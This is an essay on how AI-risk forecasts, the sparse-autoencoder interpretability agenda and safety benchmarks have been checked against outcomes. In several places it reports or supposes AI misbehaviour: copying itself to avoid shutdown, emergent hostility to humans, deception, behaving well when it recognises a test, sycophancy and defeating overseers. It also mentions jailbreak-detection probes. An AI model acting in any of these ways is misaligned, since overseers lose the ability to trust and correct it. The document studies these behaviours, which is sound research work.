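The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. It found almost no correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their estimates of the risks by 2100. With thirty-eight questions, it could easily have missed a modest correlation, especially since many concerned unlikely events that did not occur. But even a strong correlation would leave much doubt about whose long-term forecasts to trust, because predicting a mathematics score is a different skill from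 predicting whether an AI system will turn against people.

### Searching for a question that would settle it

In April and May 2023, the institute ran an adversarial collaboration on AI risk with 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

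The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The median skeptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31. Every two weeks, each person had a call with someone from the other group, and both had to summarise the other's view. They were looking for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

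The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for questions. For the most promising ones, everyone estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers could then calculate how much each person should expect the answer to change their estimate of the risk. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and the chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35%. They would raise their risk estimate to 28% if this happened and lower it to 15.7% if it didn't. That would have made it one of the better questions for the concerned group.

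The question expected to reduce the groups' disagreement most was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find such behaviour. Learning the answer should narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

The figure is so low partly because a person's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can therefore give at most a 10% chance to ever raising that estimate to 1%, and at most a 0.5% chance to raising it to 20%. So the 5% describes what the participants expected, but a surprising result could move them much further. The skeptics gave METR's finding a 1% chance, but said it would raise their estimate of the risk about tenfold.

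These are the two groups' answers on four of the questions:

| By 2030 | Concerned: chance of this | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Skeptics: chance of this | Skeptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous behaviour | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds about the risk | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
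| Superforecasters change their minds about the risk | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Researchers find a solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 24% | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row don't fit together exactly. The middle rows show that, among the questions with answers by 2030, the most informative one for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably took a change of mind as a sign of important new evidence, rather than simply following their friends. Even so, if each group waits for its own respected members to change their minds, both could wait a long time.

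### What they disagreed about

By the end, the median skeptic's estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public had reacted to the newly released GPT-4, rather than to anything a skeptic had said.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement very well. When the organisers asked participants for the other side's best arguments, their lists mostly matched the other side's own. The groups also agreed more closely on some other questions than on their headline forecasts. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The skeptics gave a 30% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave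 40%.

The two groups disagreed most about speed. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic expected this in 2450. The skeptics started from the observations that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone is hard, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. The skeptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated.

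Readers argued about that last difference in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. One suggested that people who predict a break with history will always need longer arguments, because their opponents can point to the past. Another agreed but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people chosen for their forecasting record is a strong sign that such an argument isn't good enough.

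This would be more convincing if superforecasters had a good record on AI. As a group, they had given an average probability of only 9.7% to the four AI outcomes in the earlier table. But those low forecasts don't make the concerned group right about extinction, and most of its members had a professional interest in the subject being important.

### A standing panel

In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), found that experts expected much slower change than the heads of leading AI companies did. The experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. One of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI in November 2026.

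Panellists have since raised their expectations slightly. In spring 2026 the institute repeated a question about how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 means the most important technology of a decade and 8 means the most important of a century. Over nine months, the experts' average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

The same survey asked about time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At 80% reliability, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) acknowledges that METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey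 closed.

In early summer, the panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers in two scenarios:

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
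| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The experts therefore think much of the risk depends on how fast AI improves, which forecasters can be scored on within a few years.

Wording can still spoil a question. In the same survey, experts gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models, but the suspension didn't count because the models had already been released. The Forecasting Research Institute also had to correct its first report after readers found a mistake in how it had presented one question. According to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, that question asked panellists to predict the panel's own later judgement, which is different from predicting what AI will do.

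### Grading and revising AI timelines

The best-known published timeline is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project released in April 2025. It described AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027, and included many numerical predictions along the way.

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed forecasts they had helped write. They concluded that AI had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised this estimate to about 75%. On a test of fixing real software problems, for example, they had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

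The forecasters deserve credit for making predictions specific enough to grade, but they also chose how to grade them. Their figure of 58–66% came from averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over the individual predictions would have given 75%, and taking their median would have given 84%. Time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown on their published graph, which contained an error. The lower figure seems fairer, because the graph is what readers saw. Earthquake forecasters avoid such choices by setting the grading rules in advance.

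The project also collects forecasts a year ahead. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public attention to AI.

The AI Futures Project revised its own timelines several times in 2026. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace all of a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the three forecasters' timelines slightly and added new ways of estimating them, partly because nobody knew what time horizon would correspond to full automation.

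The November revision was much larger. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

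All of them now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their estimates of the chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

They were right to take a 4% surprise seriously, but it is less clear what should replace the old forecast. One of their methods keeps the old model and discards every simulated future that doesn't match the new speed-up, which gives a median of February 2027. That median relies on the few runs that happened to match, and the team hasn't worked out why the model was wrong. Their simpler extrapolations, which range from July 2027 to mid-2028, support the same general conclusion without the old model. However, the conclusion depends heavily on METR's estimate, which was partly a guess.

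In spring, the median expert on the institute's panel expected artificial general intelligence around 2050, if it came this century at all. The definitions differ, and the panel answered before METR's report, but one of these groups will probably look badly wrong by the end of 2027.

### Will the method work?

Almost all of these questions are about what AI will be able to do or how much harm it will cause. A funder choosing between alignment agendas would instead want to know, for example, whether a particular training method will stop a model from cheating. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, credits some people with predicting both AI's capabilities and its misalignment unusually well, but that is different from predicting which remedies will work.

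The adversarial collaboration came closest, with its question about a solution to alignment. The two groups agreed on how likely a solution was, but a solution would have removed most of the concerned group's worry and changed nothing for the skeptics. The question was also much too broad to help anyone judge which agenda is sound.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested how well human experts and a language model could forecast the results of individual experiments. They took pairs of ideas from published papers, such as two ways of getting past a model's safeguards, and asked which had performed better on benchmarks. In natural language processing, the experts were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. The language model, which was trained for the task and had access to earlier papers, was right 64.4% of the time.

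In terms of the earlier odds table, the experts' verdict did not improve the odds, while the model's multiplied them by about 1.8, between the lax review and the strict one. The comparison involved only 25 experts, and a benchmark result falls far short of showing that a method helps with dangerous systems. Still, the comparison is a reason for caution about relying on an experienced researcher's feeling that an idea will work.

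Alignment researchers have been surprised too. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code could make it express hostility to humans in unrelated conversations. Before publishing, they showed other researchers a list of possible results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. Without that survey, many people would probably have said afterwards that they had expected the results. This is only one experiment, and it became famous because it was surprising, so it can't show how often researchers are wrong. But teams could easily run the same kind of survey before every large study.

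Collecting such forecasts is becoming cheap. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now match or beat top humans on ordinary questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI systems in a tournament last summer, but by a margin so small that it could easily have been chance. The professionals had won clearly a year earlier.

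Alexander lists conditional questions ("if X happens, will Y happen?") among the things AI forecasters have yet to prove they can answer. An alignment funder would ask questions of this kind, such as how often the next model will deceive us if we train it a certain way. Researchers can score the answer only if somebody trains the model that way and can reliably count the deceptions.

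## Sparse autoencoders: an interpretability agenda checked against its purpose

Alignment researchers have gone back and checked one of their largest research agendas, though they rarely forecast which agendas will work. From late 2023, many interpretability teams focused on sparse autoencoders, which some of the auditors above used to search a model's internal activity. In early 2025, several groups reported that much simpler tools did better than autoencoders on practical tasks. In late 2026, other researchers challenged the idea that had made autoencoders seem necessary.

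In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) quotes a 2021 statement of the agenda's purpose. Researchers hoped to reverse-engineer language models in order to explain current safety problems, identify new ones and perhaps anticipate those of future models.

### Why researchers stopped reading single neurons

Networks are hard to interpret one neuron at a time because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. Each neuron outputs a number, and researchers can collect the texts that make this number high. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so a high number could mean any of these.

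Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic favoured an explanation called superposition. According to this hypothesis, a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. The combinations overlap, but this rarely causes confusion because only a few concepts come up in any one piece of text. If the hypothesis is right, researchers have to recover the combinations before they can tell which concepts the network is using.

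A sparse autoencoder is a second network that they train to do this. It rewrites the activity of a layer as a sum of features. Each feature has a fixed direction, which is a combination of neurons, and a strength that depends on the text:

activity ≈ constant + sum of (strength of feature × direction of feature)

There are usually many more features than neurons, but only a few should be active at once. Bricken and colleagues took a layer of 512 neurons, trained autoencoders with up to 131,072 features, and studied one with 4,096 in detail. Training minimises a loss with two terms:

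loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of the feature strengths

The first term rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding the original activity accurately. The second, weighted by λ, rewards it for using few features. Suppose two neurons have activities of 3 and 4. The autoencoder could use one feature for each neuron, with strengths 3 and 4, or a single feature in the direction (0.6, 0.8) with strength 5. Both rebuild the activity perfectly, but the penalty is 7λ for the pair and 5λ for the single feature, so training favours the single feature. The loss does not depend on whether the network uses that direction, or whether knowing about it would help anyone catch a deceptive model.

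### The first proxies

Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric for whether an autoencoder was working, and wrote that they had found nothing satisfactory. They relied instead on several proxies: whether the features seemed interpretable, how often each was active, the reconstruction error, and how well the method did on toy models where they knew the right answer.

Bricken and colleagues also checked some features much more thoroughly. One responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the places where the feature was active. When they removed the feature, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. This was good evidence because the autoencoder's training had not used the model's output. An autoencoder trained on a second copy of the model, itself trained from a different random seed, contained a very similar feature. But they had picked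 these features for being easy to analyse.

When Anthropic announced *Towards Monosemanticity*, it said the next main obstacle was engineering rather than science. Other teams scaled the method up, and by 2024 researchers had trained autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

Some researchers were already worried about the proxies. A common score compared how much a model's predictions worsened when researchers replaced a layer's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction with how much they worsened when researchers replaced it with zeros. If a model's prediction error is 2.0, and rises to 2.3 with the reconstruction and 10 with zeros, the autoencoder has preserved 96% of the layer's contribution. But undoing even a small increase in error takes a lot of computing power. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting a leading autoencoder usually made a model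 about as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind worked on autoencoders, replied, "I think we just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality."

### A test on harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, tested whether the agenda was serving its purpose. They reasoned that if autoencoders would eventually help with hard problems such as catching a deceptive model, they should already make something possible that other tools did not. They tried using autoencoders to detect when a user wants help with something harmful, including in kinds of prompt absent from the detector's training data, because they expected autoencoders to have an advantage there.

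The baseline was a linear probe, a simple detector that multiplies each number in the model's activity by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. Because it can use all of the activity, it might pick up accidental patterns in those examples. A probe that could use only a few autoencoder features should be less likely to do this, and so should work better on unfamiliar prompts.

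Smith and colleagues trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other collections. Some of the test prompts contained jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) that were not in the training set. Others, such as a request to repeat a harmful text in capitals, only looked harmful.

Given one harmful and one harmless prompt from the unfamiliar set, the linear probe would rank them correctly about 99.9% of the time. A probe using a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. A probe using about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

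They also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of on the original activity. This lowered the score by only 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The reconstruction had lost information that the probe needed, and testing only familiar prompts would barely have revealed this.

The comparison was slightly unfair to autoencoders. The team had learned from an autoencoder feature for question marks that only their harmless examples contained questions. They fixed this before training the probes, which probably improved the linear probe too.

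Afterwards, Smith and colleagues thought of several explanations for the result. Harmful intent might not be a simple concept inside the model, for example, or the autoencoders might have learned it badly. They were no longer sure that even a perfect autoencoder should win. Kahneman had noticed that people easily think of such explanations once they know a result. Despite having these explanations, the team still counted the result against the method.

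### Other tests

Other groups reached similar conclusions at about the same time. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared probes on a wide range of datasets. According to Smith and colleagues, the autoencoder probes rarely won, and mainly when many of the training labels were wrong. The team that ran the comparison wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they "really wanted SAEs to win" and that promising results had repeatedly misled them. Each time they looked hard for a strong rival method, the advantage disappeared.

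AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, tested methods for detecting concepts and for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity. Autoencoders were not competitive at either, and prompting the model changed its behaviour more effectively. SAEBench compared more than 200 autoencoders on eight measures and found that gains on the usual proxies did not reliably make autoencoders more useful in practice.

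Smith and colleagues did not consider any single failure decisive, since each task might have been a bad fit for the method. They were more concerned that successes were so hard to find. Suppose a valuable method would lose to simpler methods on half of such tasks, and a method of little value would lose on 90%. One loss would then lower the probability that the method is valuable from 50% to 36%, and four independent losses would lower it to 9%. The real losses were not fully independent, because the teams used similar autoencoders and two of the tests involved probes, so the actual drop should be smaller.

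### Why the proxies gave no warning

Medical researchers had learned that a surrogate can improve while patients get no better, and the proxies used to evaluate autoencoders had a similar weakness. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the learned weights of language models with random numbers. An autoencoder trained on such a network has no learned concepts to find.

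To measure readability, they had another language model describe what activated each feature, then use the description to judge which highlighted words had actually activated it. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, features from the randomised networks scored about as well as features from the trained one. As a control, they also gave each word a new random representation every time it appeared. Features from this version scored close to chance, so the test did not give high scores to every network.

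The likely reason is that text consists of distinct, recurring items, and a random network preserves some of that structure. Most features from the random networks responded to only one or a few words. In the trained network, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts. The autoencoders had therefore picked up some of what the network had learned, but the readability score did not measure it.

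Bricken and colleagues had made the same comparison in 2023 on a one-layer model, and found that readability scores did separate the trained network from a random one. Heap and colleagues also found that random networks scored relatively low among small models, but the gap between random and trained networks narrowed as models grew. The proxy had worked on a small model but failed on the larger ones that researchers cared about.

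Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting point. In one case, two autoencoders with 131,000 features each had only 30% of them in common. This makes it hard to argue that an autoencoder lists a network's true concepts, since a second run can produce a mostly different list.

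*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, February 2026) tested the method on artificial data whose true features were known. Each data point combined about 20 of 3,200 invented features into 100 numbers. Four types of autoencoder each reproduced 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. They mainly found the most common features, which is a problem for safety work because the features auditors most want to find may be rare.

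They then trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some of their parts at or near random values, and scored them partly with tests from SAEBench:

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Readability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

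The partly random autoencoders could still learn quite a lot. In one version, each feature's direction could turn up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point, which leaves room to pick up real concepts. The comparison shows that good scores on these measures are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own concepts, but it doesn't show that autoencoders learn nothing.

### What the teams did next

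In an earlier progress update, Google DeepMind had listed its interpretability team's two main goals as scaling autoencoders to larger models and studying their basic science. After the 2025 test, Smith and colleagues stopped prioritizing that research and speculated that the field had over-invested in it. They kept autoencoders as one tool among others, and suggested that anyone improving them should work on their known failures rather than on reconstruction and sparsity scores.

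By December 2025, the Google DeepMind team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that the team now picks problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on tasks that stand in for those problems. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, in which simple steering worked better than complex methods.

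One reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that people can almost never predict how the most important breakthroughs will help, which is similar to Ngo's objection to Marks's scoring proposal. The objection is a good reason for some researchers to keep studying networks without a practical goal, but it is a weaker defence of autoencoders, because their supporters had said what autoencoders would be useful for.

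Anthropic's team changed course later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had historically aimed to understand models fully by splitting them into readable components, but over the past year had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down and that a series of incidents needed investigating, so the change was at least partly a response to new needs.

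### Finding what nobody has labelled

Supporters of autoencoders can reasonably reply that the failed tests mostly measured how well autoencoders detect known concepts, the task that suits probes best. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so somebody must already know what to look for, while an autoencoder needs no labels and could reveal a concept that nobody had thought to test for.

Smith and colleagues accept much of this and say they are particularly excited about using autoencoders to explore mysterious failures. The question-mark feature is a small example, because they doubt they would have noticed that problem with only linear probes and no manual inspection. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found the same kind of problem more simply, by reading the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe.

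In Lakatos's terms, moving from detection to discovery would be a progressive change only if it led to new successes. Audits with planted flaws can test whether it does, and the results so far are mixed. Autoencoders helped in Anthropic's 2025 auditing game and on some AuditBench models, though simpler tools did better on the latter.

### Were the neurons readable all along?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, disputed the agenda's starting claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped gather the early evidence for superposition, and now argues that he and others misread it. The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata blames this on faults in the network's design, made worse by weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the design,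 with no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the network's last layer became easy to interpret.

Language models look much more readable too. In 2023 the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' model scored 0 out of 14 for readability. Cammarata now estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one open model, Qwen3-32B, have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% have two related functions. Many apparent mixtures turn out to be extensions of a single idea. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

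Cammarata warns that the 90% depends on the threshold for weak activity and on what counts as one job. This is a serious weakness, because someone who looks hard enough can find a connection between almost any two topics. Readability was also one of the proxies that had misled researchers about autoencoders.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, provide stronger evidence from another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents wrote short descriptions of its neurons, and a second AI used them to predict whether a neuron would respond to a passage. The second AI was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, a fairly easy comparison. More impressively, the agents could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model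 Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had reported in January that describing a computation takes no more neurons than autoencoder features.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron responds to seemingly unrelated questions about a password-cracking program and the author of a Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John", since the program is called John the Ripper. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also found that facts are usually spread over many neurons, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

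Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92% of the neuron activity they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. The first detailed reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each of those neurons has one clear job, nobody can read that many for every token, so researchers would still need a way to summarise them.

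This doesn't contradict the finding that single neurons are mostly readable, and inneratom-ai plans a separate test of the 90% estimate. Superposition may also describe the small models of 2023 better than it describes today's.

### How long the correction took

Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders on harmful requests about 17 months after *Towards Monosemanticity*. Smith and colleagues ran the test because they had put so much work into autoencoders without knowing how well the method worked, not because an accident or outside review forced them to. They hoped it would outperform the alternatives, and published the result when it didn't. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* is also a negative result from researchers who had hoped the method would succeed.

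Researchers could have run this test somewhat earlier. A one-layer model was probably too simple to represent harmful intent, but larger models with autoencoders were available in 2024, and linear probes were already standard. Researchers could also have repeated the comparison with random networks as soon as they moved to larger models. That comparison took little compute, since Korznikov and colleagues trained each autoencoder in about 12 hours on a single chip.

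The starting claim went unchallenged for longer. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found their key example, a car detector whose signal seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and they published it in 2020. Cammarata says it was the only example they showed, and knows of no second published example with the right structure. A sceptical reviewer could have asked for another at any time in the following six years.

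Researchers tested neurons against the agenda's purpose much sooner than they had tested autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap (2026) published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* on the same day as their first report. It compared neurons with other tools on safety tasks. Neurons worked about as well as trained methods for steering models, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They were better than keyword searches at detecting harmful text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which had also outperformed autoencoders.

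## Which practices would show alignment whether its agendas work

Researchers could check sparse autoencoders against a practical task only because they knew which requests were harmful. Whether a practice can give a field that kind of feedback depends on the field's circumstances:

| What researchers study | Does the true answer arrive? | How soon? | Independent events so far | Does it react to being measured? | Who scores? |
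|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String theory | Not so far | Unknown | None | No | Other theorists |
| Temperatures before thermometers | Only for years that also have thermometer readings | At once | About nine for slow changes, in one key test | No | Mostly the researchers |
| Climate projections | Yes | Decades | 17 overlapping projections for one planet | No | Later climate scientists |
| Treatments for slow diseases | Yes, if someone runs the trial | Up to 13 years or more | Often 8 to 22 trials per surrogate | No, but a drug can change the marker and not the disease | Monitoring boards and regulators |
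| Moderate earthquakes in California | Yes | Days to years | About 40 in a decade | No | CSEP's software |
| Consciousness | Not directly | Unknown | A few joint experiments | Possibly | Neutral research teams |
| US nuclear weapons | Not since 1992 | Unknown | About 1,000 old tests | No | The laboratories, with some outside review |
| Planted gravitational waves | Yes | Months | Few secret tests, many open ones | No | Whoever planted the signal |
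| Flaws planted in AI models | Yes | Hours to weeks | 14 behaviours in AuditBench | Yes | Whoever planted the flaw |
| Common misbehaviour by AI in ordinary use | Yes | Weeks | A few releases per developer | Rarely, so far | Usually the developer |
| AI that could defeat its overseers | Perhaps once, too late to use | Unknown | None | Probably | Nobody |

In the cases that went best, people committed to a specific claim, which was then checked against a measurement they could not influence. The heart drug trial, the old climate projections and the earthquake forecasts all worked this way. Each also had to do better than a simple alternative: a placebo, an assumption of no change, or a map of small earthquakes. They differed most in how quickly they produced answers, and earthquake forecasters got theirs sooner by making predictions for many places at once.

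None of the earlier fields has had to study a subject that behaves well because it recognises a test. Registering an earthquake forecast, for example, does not delay the fault's slip.

Adam Shimi, who studies how alignment researchers produce knowledge, argues in *no one size fit all epistemic strategy* that methods have to fit the circumstances. Physicists succeeded partly because most of their problems were easy to study, so copying physics won't necessarily help a field whose problems are harder to study. Writing about existential risks, the philosopher Adrian Currie similarly argues that the rewards in a science should suit the problem, and that unprecedented risks need more creative work than science usually rewards. For alignment, the last three rows of the table call for different practices, and a practice that works for one may be useless for another.

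### Safety benchmarks as surrogates

Developers often support safety claims with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a score. When developers try to raise the score to reduce harm, the benchmark works like a surrogate in medicine. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 81% covered only risks that somebody had already defined, and 79% reduced safety to a pass rate.

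A pass rate doesn't account for how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common those requests are. In their data, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of self-harm requests and 15.2% of sexual ones, a sevenfold difference. Sexual requests were also about 120 times as common, so by their formula the model's exposure was about 800 times as high for sexual requests as for self-harm requests.

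A surrogate is also poor evidence for a treatment if it would have improved anyway. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested safety benchmarks for this problem. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense, and found the weighted combination that best captured the differences between the models. It accounted for 71% of the variation, so they used it as a single ability score. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark ranked the models in the same order:

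| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages; used in research on supervising stronger models | 89% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
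| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By this measure, several safety benchmarks were effectively ability tests. The negative figures mean that more able models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

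A benchmark with a high correlation may still measure something relevant to safety, since more capable models may really be more truthful. But the correlation makes a rising score weak evidence for any particular safety method. A low correlation doesn't validate a benchmark either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, since random numbers would also have a low correlation.

Newer audits have found other faults. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined four sets of harmful requests that contribute to a widely used safety score. On three of them, the average model passed 92–94% of the items. A pass on such a test hardly distinguishes one model from another, so the test is close to the useless review in the first odds table. The fourth, HarmBench, did separate the models, but its single score mixed several traits. Statistical models with one score predicted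 the results much worse than one with separate scores for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, looked at benchmarks for agents, which are models that act by using tools. One of these, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answered "unsafe" would score:

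F1 = 2 × 0.527 ÷ (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

That beats five of the 21 models tested, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

Wang and colleagues also found that three benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, came first on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but on R-Judge it wrongly called 96% of the harmless records unsafe. AgentHarm's score doesn't distinguish between refusing a harmful task and being unable to do it, which may have helped a weak model. The benchmarks measure different things, so they can disagree without being faulty, but a developer can't substitute one for another. Wang and colleagues had seen an apparent trade-off between the two benchmarks with only seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but it disappeared with 18 (+0.02).

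None of these studies checks whether a better score leads to less harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour. Companies do monitor their products in use, but *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) points out that clicks and retention measure whether a product serves the company's goals, rather than whether it reduces harm.

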